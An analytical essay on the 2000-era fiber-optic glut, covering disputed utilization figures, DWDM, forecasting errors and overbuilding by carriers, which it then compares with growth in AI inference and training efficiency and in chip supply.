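The best-known measure of the surplus is that only 2.7 percent of the fiber installed nationwide was in use. Dreazen reported the figure in the Wall Street Journal in 2002 and credited TeleGeography. The original source may be the firm's report *Terrestrial Bandwidth 2002*, published that April, but Mark (2002), describing the report in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*, mentions only that supply far exceeded need, not the percentage. The figure was still circulating in 2023, when Täht repeated it from an essay on the telecom bubble.

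Taken literally, Dreazen's sentence means that more than 97 percent of the strands were dark. No other careful count comes close to that:

| Figure | What it probably measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Share of American carriers' fibers that were lit | Merrill Lynch, 2001 |
| About 25% | Share of backbone fibers that were lit | Estimates cited by the TIA, 2002 |
| 22% | Share of fibers lit on 22 major routes | TeleChoice, 2001 |
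| 10% | Share of fibers carrying traffic | TeleGeography, about 2002 |
| 10.7% | Average use of installed capacity, including backup | Merrill Lynch, 2002 |
| 3% | Average use of installed capacity, excluding backup | Merrill Lynch, 2001 |
| 2.7% | Lit share of potential capacity | TeleGeography, 2002 |

The 2.7 percent makes more sense as the lit share of potential capacity. If a quarter of the fibers were lit and a tenth of the channels on them were working, 2.5 percent of potential capacity would be lit. The 2.7 percent is also close to TeleGeography's figures for Chicago and Europe. This reading is an inference, but the literal reading contradicts even TeleGeography's own estimate that 10 percent of fibers carried traffic.

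People confused other percentages in the same way. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that only 5 percent of fiber in the ground was active. Hardy suggests that such a guess sounded plausible because it was close to Merrill Lynch's 3 percent, although Merrill Lynch had estimated that 35 percent of fibers were lit. The 3 percent was an average of traffic over time and excluded backup capacity, which one of the bank's analysts put at about 40 percent of a typical network. According to Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001), average use had been only about 15 percent between 1985 and 1990. The bank expected carriers to start buying again when use returned to that level, so 3 percent was low but much closer to normal than it looked.

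### The case that there was no glut

In 2001, the consulting firm TeleChoice and its main telecommunications client, the network company Williams Communications, denied that there was a widespread fiber glut. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) reports their claim that only three American routes had one: New York to Chicago, Denver to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to San Francisco. eWeek's *Study fiber glut running out fast* gives the number as four. TeleChoice had studied 22 routes between the 12 largest cities and found 14 of them at or near capacity, which in practice meant that their networks were running at about 70 percent.

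Williams had an interest in this finding, since it had borrowed heavily to build a network and needed investors' confidence. But TeleChoice also counted the dark fiber. Channel Futures' *Yes, Virginia, There is a Glut* (2001) reports that the average route had 690 fibers, about 150 of them lit. Dallas to Houston had 1,073 fibers with 168 lit, while Denver to San Francisco had only 212 with 108 lit. National averages don't show these differences, which matter because a carrier short of capacity to San Francisco can't use dark fiber in Texas.

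TeleChoice and TeleGeography could both be right because they measured different ratios. TeleChoice compared the capacity that telephone, Internet and other services had requested with the capacity of the working equipment. TeleGeography compared the capacity of the working equipment with everything the fiber could carry. Suppose a route has TeleChoice's average number of fibers, and each lit fiber has 8 working channels out of a possible 80, in line with TeleGeography's estimate, with each channel carrying 10 gigabits per second.

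| Measure | Terabits per second | Share of lit capacity | Share of potential capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential capacity (690 × 80 channels) | 552 | | 100% |
| Lit capacity (150 × 8 channels) | 12 | 100% | 2.2% |
| Capacity assigned to services, at 70% | 8.4 | 70% | 1.5% |
| Average traffic, at 10% | 1.2 | 10% | 0.2% |

This route would soon need more equipment, but an investor wondering whether anyone needed another cable would see that 98 percent of the potential capacity was still unused.

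TeleChoice went further and predicted that the dark fiber itself could run out by 2003 or 2004. Filling the whole route in the example within three years would require demand to grow 3.6-fold every year. The firm's chief strategist, Russ McGuire, admitted that the model included new applications nobody had foreseen, such as machines sending one another status reports. Bandwidth traders told Channel Futures that using up the fiber would take a miraculous surge in demand.

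A year later, the fiber manufacturer OFS Fitel predicted a shortage of lit capacity by the winter of 2002. Merrill Lynch had put average use at 10.7 percent of capacity, and OFS Fitel assumed that data traffic peaked at 10 times its average, so peak demand would be 107 percent of capacity. The factor of 10 is questionable. Merrill Lynch's analysts thought the ratio was closer to 5 or 6, which gives a peak of 54 to 64 percent, just below the 70 percent at which planners usually add capacity. Hecht's ratio of 3 to 4 for Internet traffic gives a peak of no more than 43 percent.

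The TIA's range of ratios helps to explain the disagreement. It gave 15 to 1 for private lines, 3 to 1 for voice, and between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1 for the Internet, depending on how much traffic shared a line. Traffic on a single company's line can jump from almost nothing to full capacity, but traffic on a backbone is much smoother because thousands of customers peak at different times. The TIA's president had warned in the spring that some callers might not get a dial tone. By November, the association had concluded that most long-haul routes between the largest cities had enough capacity for the next year or two. It still expected shortages within cities, where carriers had lit 45 to 75 percent of their fiber, and on some routes between smaller cities.

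Prices are better evidence than any of these ratios, since they don't depend on anyone's definition of capacity. Mark reports that a 155-megabit line between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002. Lit capacity can't have been scarce on a route where the price fell by more than 90 percent in two years. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, reports a partial answer from McGuire, who said the new carriers had large debts, needed cash, and priced capacity to win the next sale. That can explain why prices fell below cost, but carriers can only undercut one another for long if they have unsold capacity.

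A TeleChoice executive gave a better version of the argument in the Rocky Mountain News article *Fiber-optic fallout*. The Denver-to-Chicago route had 800 fibers, which the executive considered about right for the long term, but probably eight companies had laid them when two or three should have.

### Adding channels one at a time

Carriers paid nothing for most of the potential capacity until they bought the equipment to use it. They bought the multiplexers and amplifiers with the first channel, then added transmitters as customers appeared, as few as one at a time. Broadwing could therefore have room for 80 channels on each fiber without buying 80 sets of lasers and receivers.

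A dark fiber tied up little money, judging by the costs given earlier for Qwest's cable and Ciena's equipment. Once the trench was open, a pair of fibers 600 kilometers long cost about $150,000, at roughly $200 per fiber mile, while a DWDM system cost $500,000 to $2 million. When manufacturers moved from 16 channels of 2.5 gigabits per second to 80 channels of 10, the dark pair's potential capacity rose 20-fold at no extra cost to its owner.

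The fraction of potential capacity in use is therefore a poor measure of wasted money. If it falls from 20 percent to 1 percent because better equipment becomes available, the carrier has lost nothing it paid for, although its competitors can now expand just as cheaply. Odlyzko made a similar distinction in December 2002, describing a huge excess of long-haul fiber but smaller excesses of optical equipment and routers. Equipment also became obsolete faster, which helped clear the surplus.

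The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) describes a loop under downtown Bellevue, Washington, on which a group led by the carrier 360networks spent an estimated $10 million. The builders opened a 16-foot-wide trench at a busy intersection and bored 2,000 feet under a stream, where the tunnel collapsed and they had to dig it again. They never finished pulling cable through the loop, and 360networks went bankrupt without lighting any of it. Digging is unusually expensive in cities, but long-haul builders also spent most of their money before they sent any light through their fiber.

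Carriers had traditionally upgraded a system when it was 50 to 70 percent full, but KMI found that after the crash they planned to wait until it reached 80 percent or more. Broadwing's DeLong told Hardy that the company wanted to get much closer to running out of capacity before adding more, so it had to be able to add it much faster. Plentiful dark fiber made this possible, because adding a channel takes far less time than building a new route, which the TIA said could take two years.

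### What happened to the dark fiber?

Carriers used part of the surplus as demand grew. Around 2010, Cablefax's *TeleGeography long haul bandwidth demand grows* reported that international capacity requirements had risen more than 22-fold in seven years, or about 55 percent a year. Operators had mostly met this growth by adding wavelengths, and the fiber shortage TeleChoice had predicted hadn't arrived. Nearly 90 percent of the American land networks in TeleGeography's survey planned to light more wavelengths in 2010.

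Many strands may never have been needed. If carriers had lit 1 percent of potential capacity in 2002 and increased that amount by 50 percent a year, they would have taken a little over 11 years to use all of the 2002 potential. By then, coherent equipment could carry about 10 times as much on the same fiber, enough for nearly six more years of growth. This rough calculation ignores new cables and treats the whole country as one route, although some routes would have filled much sooner.

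In the 2023 reply to Täht, Odlyzko gave his impression that much of the fiber from around 2000 was never lit, because better fiber came on the market. In at least some cases, carriers instead blew newer fiber through empty conduits from the same period. It had been common to bury four conduits and fill only one. He based this on conversations with people in the industry and asked the network operators on the mailing list for solid data, even from a single large carrier.

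The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. In 2002, OFS Fitel expected 40-gigabit channels to make obsolete any old fiber that already needed dispersion compensation at 10 gigabits. Coherent receivers later removed the need for that compensation, making standard fiber from before the boom useful again. Carriers with unused fiber of this kind therefore had less reason to replace it than OFS Fitel, which sold the replacement, had predicted.

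Nobody seems to have published a count of the boom-era strands that carriers eventually lit, replaced or abandoned. Some may be impossible to count. Täht wondered how much of the fiber was broken or inaccessible, or could no longer be located because the databases had been lost.

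## Was the glut caused by DWDM or by wrong demand forecasts?

Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, fiber miles grew fivefold, capacity per fiber grew a hundredfold, and demand grew fourfold. New fiber alone would have roughly kept up with demand, while DWDM alone would have produced a large surplus. DWDM therefore explains most of the unused potential capacity, but much less of the money that companies lost, because they had to pay for trenches no matter how much each fiber could carry.

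### Removing one cause at a time

| Case, end of 1997 to end of 2001 | Growth in potential capacity | Growth in demand | Capacity growth ÷ demand growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new fiber, no DWDM | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| New fiber, no DWDM | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| DWDM, no new fiber | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Both, as happened | 500 | 4 | 125 |
| Both, but Internet traffic doubles every 100 days | 500 | 2,500 | 0.2 |

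Even if capacity per fiber grew only 20-fold, the more cautious estimate, DWDM alone outgrew demand by a factor of five. The fivefold increase in the amount of fiber equals 2.3 doublings, and a 100-fold increase in capacity per fiber equals 6.6. If each doubling counts equally, DWDM supplied about three-quarters of the growth in potential capacity, or about two-thirds on the cautious estimate.

If DWDM alone had caused the surplus, few carriers would have been hurt. AT&T, MCI, Sprint and WorldCom would have owned most of the fiber and could have bought lasers and receivers as customers appeared. They would not have had to pay for new trenches, and they would have had fewer rivals to undercut them.

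The last row shows the demand that believers in the 100-day claim expected. Four years contain 14.6 periods of 100 days, so Internet traffic, doubling in each, would have grown about 25,000-fold. Because it started as a tenth of the total, total demand would have reached about 2,500 times its 1997 level, five times what the new capacity could have carried. But if potential capacity had equaled demand at the end of 1997 and then grown at a steady rate, the shortage would not have begun until the spring of 2000. An investor who believed the claim could therefore have seen idle fiber in 1999 and found no reason to doubt the claim.

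According to Odlyzko, planners assumed a far too high growth rate for the Internet and mistakenly applied it to the entire network. The first mistake was far worse. A planner who knew that Internet traffic doubled yearly, but wrongly applied that rate to all traffic, would have forecast 16-fold growth over the four years, far less than the 500-fold increase in capacity. Internet traffic would have had to grow more than eightfold every year to use up that increase.

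### What these sums cannot show

The growth factors also depended on one another. Without DWDM, carriers with full routes would have had to lay more cable, and the higher costs would probably have kept prices up and traffic down. They could also have moved from 2.5 to 10 gigabits per second on a single channel, where their fiber allowed it. Combined with five times the fiber, this upgrade would have raised potential capacity 20-fold, so there might have been a surplus even without DWDM.

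The forecasts influenced the technology too. Coffman and Odlyzko write that the Internet's growth, and the belief that it was growing even faster, led to a surge in research and development as well as investment. Ciena had a 16-channel system before WorldCom's press release of February 1997, so the 100-day claim can't have started DWDM, but it may well have helped attract funding for the later 80-channel systems. If so, better forecasts would have reduced both the amount of new fiber and the gain in capacity per fiber.

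Potential capacity also differs from capacity for sale. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, used this point in June 2001 to dismiss fears of a glut. According to a Qwest filing, Nacchio said that every dollar spent laying fiber required another $1 or $2 to light it, and that owners wouldn't spend this without a satisfactory return. Nacchio considered it a sunk cost fallacy to expect them to light fiber at a loss because they had already paid for it.

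Nacchio was right that dark fiber carries nothing, but his figures also show why it threatened prices. An owner who has already spent $1 on laying fiber will light it if customers will cover the further $1 or $2 that lighting it costs, but needs $2 or $3 to recover the whole investment. Competition can therefore push prices down to between half and two-thirds of the full cost, and owners will still light more fiber. Shread (2001), in *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*, noted that somebody had paid billions for the unused fiber and received nothing in return.

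Carriers were also unlikely to use some of the equipment they had already bought. Lightwave's *There is no fibre glut* (2002) reports an estimate from RHK that perhaps 64 percent of the slots for 10-gigabit channels were full, while 50 to 70 percent of those for 2.5-gigabit channels were empty. Janice Haber of OFS Fitel, who cited the estimate, said the faster equipment had a 40 percent cost advantage. Moving old fiber onto it meant disconnecting customers, so carriers installed new equipment alongside the old. Haber's company wanted carriers to buy more fiber, but the reasons for leaving the old slots empty are credible.

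National totals also hide differences between routes, and prices can too. TeleChoice said most carriers charged a standard unit price whatever the route. Lightwave's *TeleChoice launches strategic network capital planning model for telecom carriers, vendors* (2001) reports that prices had fallen even where no capacity was available and customers waited months for service. A falling price is therefore weaker evidence of a surplus on a particular route than of a national surplus.

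### Reckless plans or honest uncertainty?

Odlyzko blames planners rather than engineers. Companies drew up business plans in "willful disregard of real demand," and engineers found ways to supply the capacity, but the customers never came. He points out that telecommunications services as a whole did not crash. Total revenue was still rising, wireless was booming, and the decline at long-distance carriers was mainly in voice. The crash hit equipment suppliers, whose sales had depended on what he calls an unsustainable burst of investment. This fits the Internet traffic figures, which show steady growth and no sudden loss of customers.

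Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, put more weight on the difficulty of forecasting. They argue that changes in technology and regulation set off the boom and made market forecasts highly uncertain and, as it turned out, highly inaccurate. The main regulatory change was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone markets to competition. Internet traffic had also just grown about a hundredfold in two years, so past growth was a poor guide to future growth.

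This explanation doesn't require investors to be irrational. Suppose that in 1997 an investor saw a 5 percent chance that Internet traffic would double every 100 days for four years, raising total demand about 2,500-fold, and a 95 percent chance that total demand would grow fourfold. The investor's average forecast would be 0.05 × 2,500 + 0.95 × 4, or about 129-fold growth. Extra strands were cheap once a trench was open, so it could make sense to lay many of them even though they would probably stay dark.

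Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for decisions made in 1999 than for those made in 1997, because by October 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko had published evidence that traffic was doubling only once a year. Yet about 64 percent of the route miles that national carriers added and owned between the end of 1996 and the end of 2001 came after 1998, according to figures in Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004). Some of those projects were already under way, since a long route can take two years to build. But companies were still announcing new ones, and WorldCom kept repeating its claim.

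Even people with good traffic figures found the surplus hard to judge. In July 2001, Coffman and Odlyzko knew that capacity greatly exceeded demand, but they thought the two might roughly balance within a few years. By December 2002, Odlyzko was advising people to think of long-haul fiber as a free resource. Uncertainty about how long the surplus would last is easier to defend than the unchecked belief that traffic was doubling every 100 days.

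### Too many carriers on the same routes

A correct forecast of total traffic would not have prevented a surplus if each company expected to win most of it. Hardy (2014), in *The most important story of the last 30 years*, recalls eight carriers that each planned to win 60 percent of the market and all focused on the same five routes. If each had built for its expected share, together they would have built 4.8 times what the market needed. Hardy's numbers are a journalist's summary rather than a count, but Global Crossing made a similar mistake. It forecast demand about correctly but underestimated its rivals.

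TeleChoice's data show how this could happen on particular routes. The three routes it called oversupplied, including New York to Chicago, all had a history of shortages, and nearly every new network project in the previous several years had added capacity on them. Each builder had responded sensibly to the same shortage, but the capacity they added together exceeded demand.

The three oversupplied routes were among the most popular in the country, which contradicts the defense of the study by TeleChoice's president, Christine Heckart. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* quotes her as saying that there might be unused capacity in the middle of Nebraska but not in the "high-growth corridors."

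The Telecommunications Industry Association also found that carriers had built mainly between the same large cities. Lightwave reported that fiber deployment across the whole market grew by a factor of only 1.5 in the three years when backbone fiber grew fivefold.

To test whether too many companies had built networks, Hogendorn separated the miles each carrier owned from those it had swapped or leased. A carrier could obtain fibers or conduit space on another company's route through an indefeasible right of use, a contract that typically lasts 20 years. Companies usually advertised all their miles together, so Hogendorn went through their filings, press releases and maps route by route.

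| National carriers | End of 1996 | End of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total route miles, including swaps and leases | 104,444 | 396,125 |
| Owned route miles | 100,943 | 210,516 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized carriers, by total miles | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized carriers, by owned miles | 3.9 | 8.1 |

By 2001 there were 19 national networks, but swaps and leases accounted for 62 percent of the miles added since 1996. Frontier, whose network Global Crossing bought, reached 20,000 route miles without owning any of them. Most of the newly built routes belonged to AT&T, WorldCom and the newcomers Qwest, Level 3 and Williams. Hogendorn concludes that only the swapping and leasing was excessive, and that the industry's losses came more from companies' willingness to sell rights to use their routes than from overbuilding.

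Hogendorn also looked for signs that carriers were expanding to get ahead of their rivals. The evidence for this was reasonably good for total miles and mixed for owned miles. The test had only about 100 observations, each covering one carrier in one year, and used revenue in place of traffic because carriers kept their traffic data secret.

The distinction between owning and leasing is useful, but it doesn't absolve the builders of blame for the glut. From 1997 to 2001, owned route miles grew by 83 percent, while the American telecommunications industry's inflation-adjusted revenue grew by 19 percent. Route miles also don't measure how many fibers are in each cable. If fiber miles grew fivefold while owned route miles grew 1.8-fold, the average owned route had about 2.7 times as many fibers at the end as at the start. This figure is approximate because Hogendorn left out regional networks.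 The new fiber came more from larger cables than from additional routes.

Leasing also made it easier for a company to leave the market. Hogendorn compares the carriers with nineteenth-century railroads, which often emerged from bankruptcy with the same track and less debt, so the number of competitors stayed the same. A carrier with leased fiber could withdraw instead. EPIK, for example, shrank from 11,500 route miles in 2000 to 1,244 in Florida a year later. But the fiber it had used elsewhere stayed in the ground, where another company could light it.

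### Switching became a problem

In each major city, switching equipment directs incoming channels toward their destinations. Newman argued in March 2001 that this equipment had become the scarce resource. A link of 57.6 terabits per second would need 5,760 boxes of the kind carriers were using, each filling a seven-foot rack, just to handle the channels at one end. The best new optical switches had 512 ports of 2.5 gigabits per second each, or 1.28 terabits per second in total, so the same link would need 45 of them. Newman expected switch capacity to double every 18 months, more slowly than fiber capacity. Lighting more fiber would therefore have made the problem worse.

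However, Newman's figures are seriously flawed because 57.6 terabits per second was a cable's maximum capacity, with every fiber lit and every channel in use. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates for the end of 2000 put all American long-distance traffic, including telephone calls, at 82,000 to 102,000 terabytes a month. That is an average of about 250 to 310 gigabits per second, at most a quarter of one such switch's capacity. A real network needs switches in many cities and spare capacity for peaks and backup paths, but far fewer than 45 switches for every link.

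Newman also had a commercial interest, because his company, Altamar, was developing a switch that it expected to expand to 1 petabit per second. Light Reading's *Altamar Cans Its Optical Switch* (2002) reports that Altamar's parent company stopped the project 18 months later, and calls it "another optical switch project" to end. The parent, Ditech Communications (2002), announced at the same time that it would cut its workforce by 30 percent. One failed product doesn't disprove a shortage, especially when customers have run out of money. But the surplus of optical and routing equipment that Odlyzko described that year counts against a shortage, though it was smaller than the fiber surplus.

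Newman was more convincing about labor and delay. To provide a fast cross-country circuit, a carrier had to set it up separately on each ring along the way, and then a technician had to connect the rings by hand with patch cables. Dark fiber along the route did not shorten that work. Remotely controlled switches would have helped, even if the existing switches had plenty of capacity.

### The connection to customers

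The shortage was clearer at the edges of the network. Fordahl reported in 2002 that fiber connections to homes and businesses were still relatively scarce. In *an unsolved mystery*, a survey in Laser Focus World, Hecht calls this access network the real bottleneck but warns that nobody had measured it well. People often said that only 5 percent of business buildings had fiber, but Hecht could not find the source of that number or whether it counted gas stations as well as large offices.

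TeleGeography's figures for six large metropolitan markets have similar problems. The firm estimated that bandwidth within the cities was 88 gigabits per second, half the long-haul bandwidth passing through them. It put business Internet connections at less than 4 gigabits per second, which Hecht found believable only as an average of Internet traffic that excluded large corporate backups. The numbers are rough, but they agree with the trade association's finding that carriers had lit a much larger share of their fiber within cities than between them.

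More capacity between cities can't speed up a customer's slow local connection. One 10-gigabit channel could carry the full output of nearly 180,000 modems running at 56 kilobits per second, so lighting a second channel would not make those users' connections any faster.

Cheaper long-haul capacity couldn't lower customers' bills much. Odlyzko estimated in December 2002 that American businesses and other non-residential customers spent about $15 billion a year on Internet connections. Carrying all American backbone traffic would have cost about $2 billion at market prices, even if the purchased lines ran at only 30 percent of capacity. If that cost had fallen to zero and carriers had passed on the entire saving, these customers' bills would have dropped by about 13 percent. Odlyzko estimated the backbone's share of a home broadband bill at around $3 a month.

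The established carriers had an advantage because they already served millions of telephone customers. An AT&T spokesman told Fordahl that the company had never built in the hope that customers would come, because "our customers are already here." Newcomers such as Global Crossing mainly sold plain data transport, and customers could easily switch to a cheaper supplier.

Better access would have increased traffic, but probably not as fast as the forecasts required. Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic on companies' internal networks, which usually had adequate bandwidth, tended to at most double each year, as on the Swiss university network. People wanted new applications rather than bandwidth itself, and they took years to adopt them. By 2001, Internet telephony had been "the next big thing" for at least four years, but its effect was still modest.

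## Which efficiency gains in AI resemble adding wavelengths?

DWDM multiplied the capacity of fiber that carriers had already buried. The closest equivalent in AI would be anything that raises the output of chips already running in data centers. Only some of what people call efficiency gains do this.

Better serving software comes closest to adding wavelengths, because a company can install it without buying hardware. This software runs a trained AI model and returns answers to users (inference). Better models and training methods also let old chips do more, by reducing the computing needed for a given result. New chips are faster and give more speed per dollar, but each one is like another cable because it adds capacity only after someone buys it and finds the electricity to run it.

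Fiber capacity was the product of fibers, channels and line rate. The supply of AI has a similar form:

**AI supply = chips × speed per chip × useful output per operation**

The first two factors give the number of operations per second the chips are rated to perform. The third covers how much of that rated speed the software uses and how many operations the model needs for a given answer. For inference, the simplest measure of output is the number of tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word each) that a model reads and writes.

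### How software gets more from a chip

A model handles a request in two phases. It first reads the whole request at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory, and most of the arithmetic units wait while it does. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* that this second phase depends mainly on memory speed.

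SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) give an example with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which can together read 64 terabytes per second from memory. GLM-5, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has to read about 21 gigabytes of parameters for each token when each parameter is stored in four bits. Memory bandwidth therefore limits one user to about 3,000 tokens per second.

Batching lets a chip fetch parameters once and use them to work on many users' answers, but each user waits longer for each token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. A chip's capacity can therefore vary about 30-fold depending on how long its users will wait, whereas a fiber with 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second carries 800 gigabits per second regardless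 of who is using it.

Lower-precision arithmetic represents each number with fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four halves the data the chip has to fetch, and recent chips also do four-bit arithmetic faster. The rounding can make answers worse. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Patel and colleagues found very slightly lower scores at four bits, but they used a very easy mathematics test that could hide a larger loss.

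Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. A small model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as generating a single token. In a variant called multi-token prediction, extra parts of the large model make the predictions. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, this variant cut the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens.

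These savings don't simply multiply. Speculative decoding helps less with large batches, which already keep the arithmetic units busy and leave less idle time for checking guesses. It also helps less with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Different guesses can need different parameters, so the chip has to fetch more of them.

### Testing the same chips again

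SemiAnalysis, a research firm, launched the benchmark InferenceMAX in October 2025 and later renamed it InferenceX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) observe in *InferenceMAX* that new hardware brings a jump in performance each year, while software improves every day. The benchmark therefore keeps retesting the same chips with newer software.

By February 2026, output per NVIDIA B200 chip had doubled at some user speeds in four months, and a newer AMD chip had nearly doubled its output in less than two months. But the older H200, running NVIDIA's own serving software, had not improved since October because it was already close to its theoretical peak for the task. How much more a chip can improve seems to depend heavily on how long engineers have been working on it.

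The benchmark uses random text and turns off prefix caching, a technique that saves work when several requests begin the same way. Patel and colleagues therefore treat its results as a minimum for real systems. But engineers from the chip makers help tune the tests, and few customers have such help.

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and companies submit their own results in fixed rounds. NVIDIA compared its GB300 chips' results from the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds. In the "server" tests, the system must answer requests within time limits, while in the "offline" tests it can process them in whatever order is most efficient.

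| Test | Tokens per second per chip, September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

The geometric mean of the gains is about 1.7-fold, but the best-known figure is 2.77-fold. Much of that larger gain came from narrowing the gap between tests with and without time limits. Under time limits, DeepSeek-R1 ran at half its unrestricted speed in the first round and at 82 percent in the second. For Llama, an older model of a simpler design, the ratio rose from 76 to 96 percent, which left little more to gain this way.

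NVIDIA attributes the DeepSeek gains to faster basic routines, fewer separate steps and a better division of work among the chips. It chose which comparisons to publish, and it started from each chip's first submission, when the software was least mature. It also calculated the per-chip figures itself, because MLPerf ranks whole systems. Even so, these are real gains on the same hardware. For the next round, in September 2026, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a further software gain of up to 1.6-fold.

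New models offer the same kind of early gains as new chips. NVIDIA reports that speculative decoding tripled the output per chip for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per second, at a fixed speed for each user. Together with other software improvements, this cut the cost per token fivefold in the two months after the model's release. That rate could not plausibly continue for a year, because it would compound to a 15,000-fold gain.

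In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From 2024 to 2026, nearly all the speedup came from methods that needed fewer operations. Everything else, including better use of the chip, contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup, because the contest started with highly optimized software that left few easy improvements.

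### Doing the same work with fewer operations

Researchers express gains from better training methods as a ratio. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, its gain is 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a widely used estimate covering 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The computing needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold gain each year.

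The estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced it. They took a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older versions. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

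They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gave the following account:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training text contributed 3.7.
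- All the other improvements together contributed about 2.6.

The total is about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The first two gains depend on scale. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods might have improved efficiency 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have given through better hardware.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than the systems they are meant to describe. The extrapolation reaches 1.3 × 10²² operations, about a million times the point where the fitted trends begin, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the factor of 352. The study also did not test better training data, and its analysis ends in 2023. But its main result, that the gain depends on scale, already appears within the measured range.

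A carrier that used Ciena's 16-channel system on one fiber got the same gain per fiber as a carrier that used it on 40, but an AI developer gets the full gain from a scale-dependent method only by using more computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training computing multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or the amount of computing, whichever is smaller. Once the quality of the algorithms exceeds the amount of computing, improving them further adds no capability until the developer has more chips.

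Another possible explanation in the paper is that researchers looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected computing to keep growing. If so, a chip shortage might lead them to look for methods that save computing at a fixed scale, which would resemble DWDM much more closely.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers would appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage and shows no improvement over time.

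For companies that serve models to customers, the price of a given result matters more than the cost of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To isolate the technical part, the study looks only at open models, which controls for the effects of competition, and removes the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain is about threefold per year. On one test of graduate-level science questions, it is 3.22-fold (90 percent confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75). This estimate combines gains from better models and better serving software.

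Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute needed halves about every two months. This measures how quickly developers can catch up to a level others have already reached. They may copy known methods or learn from stronger models, so the figure probably overstates how fast the leading developers improve. It also relies partly on subjective weights.

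*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because one measures training compute, another measures the price of answers, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

### What new chips add

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar spent has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It grew only about 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300.

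To get these figures, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type sold in a quarter by their peak performance and divided the total by what buyers paid. Peak performance can differ greatly from performance on real work. The method also values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what they cost to make, which makes them look cheaper than chips sold at a profit, and it counts chips when they are sold, although some aren't put to use until later.

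The gain from the newest generation, Vera Rubin, depends heavily on the task. NVIDIA (2026) reports gains of 1.4 to 2 times per chip over the GB300 in MLPerf's November 2026 training tests. Its best MLPerf result for inference was a gain of 3.7 times. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used serving program, measured 7.8 times the output of the earlier GB200 on a test that replays the work of coding agents.

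That last figure is larger than the improvement in the hardware. The new chip has five times the GB200's four-bit arithmetic speed and about 2.4 times its memory speed. The test compares the chips at the same speed per user. A faster chip can reach that speed with a larger batch, so its total output can rise by more than its arithmetic or memory speed. Newer software may also have helped.

### One year of growth in supply

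According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate and few chips are retired, total installed computing power will grow at about the same rate. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed per chip rises by 36 percent a year. The number of chips must therefore be growing about 1.84-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.36).
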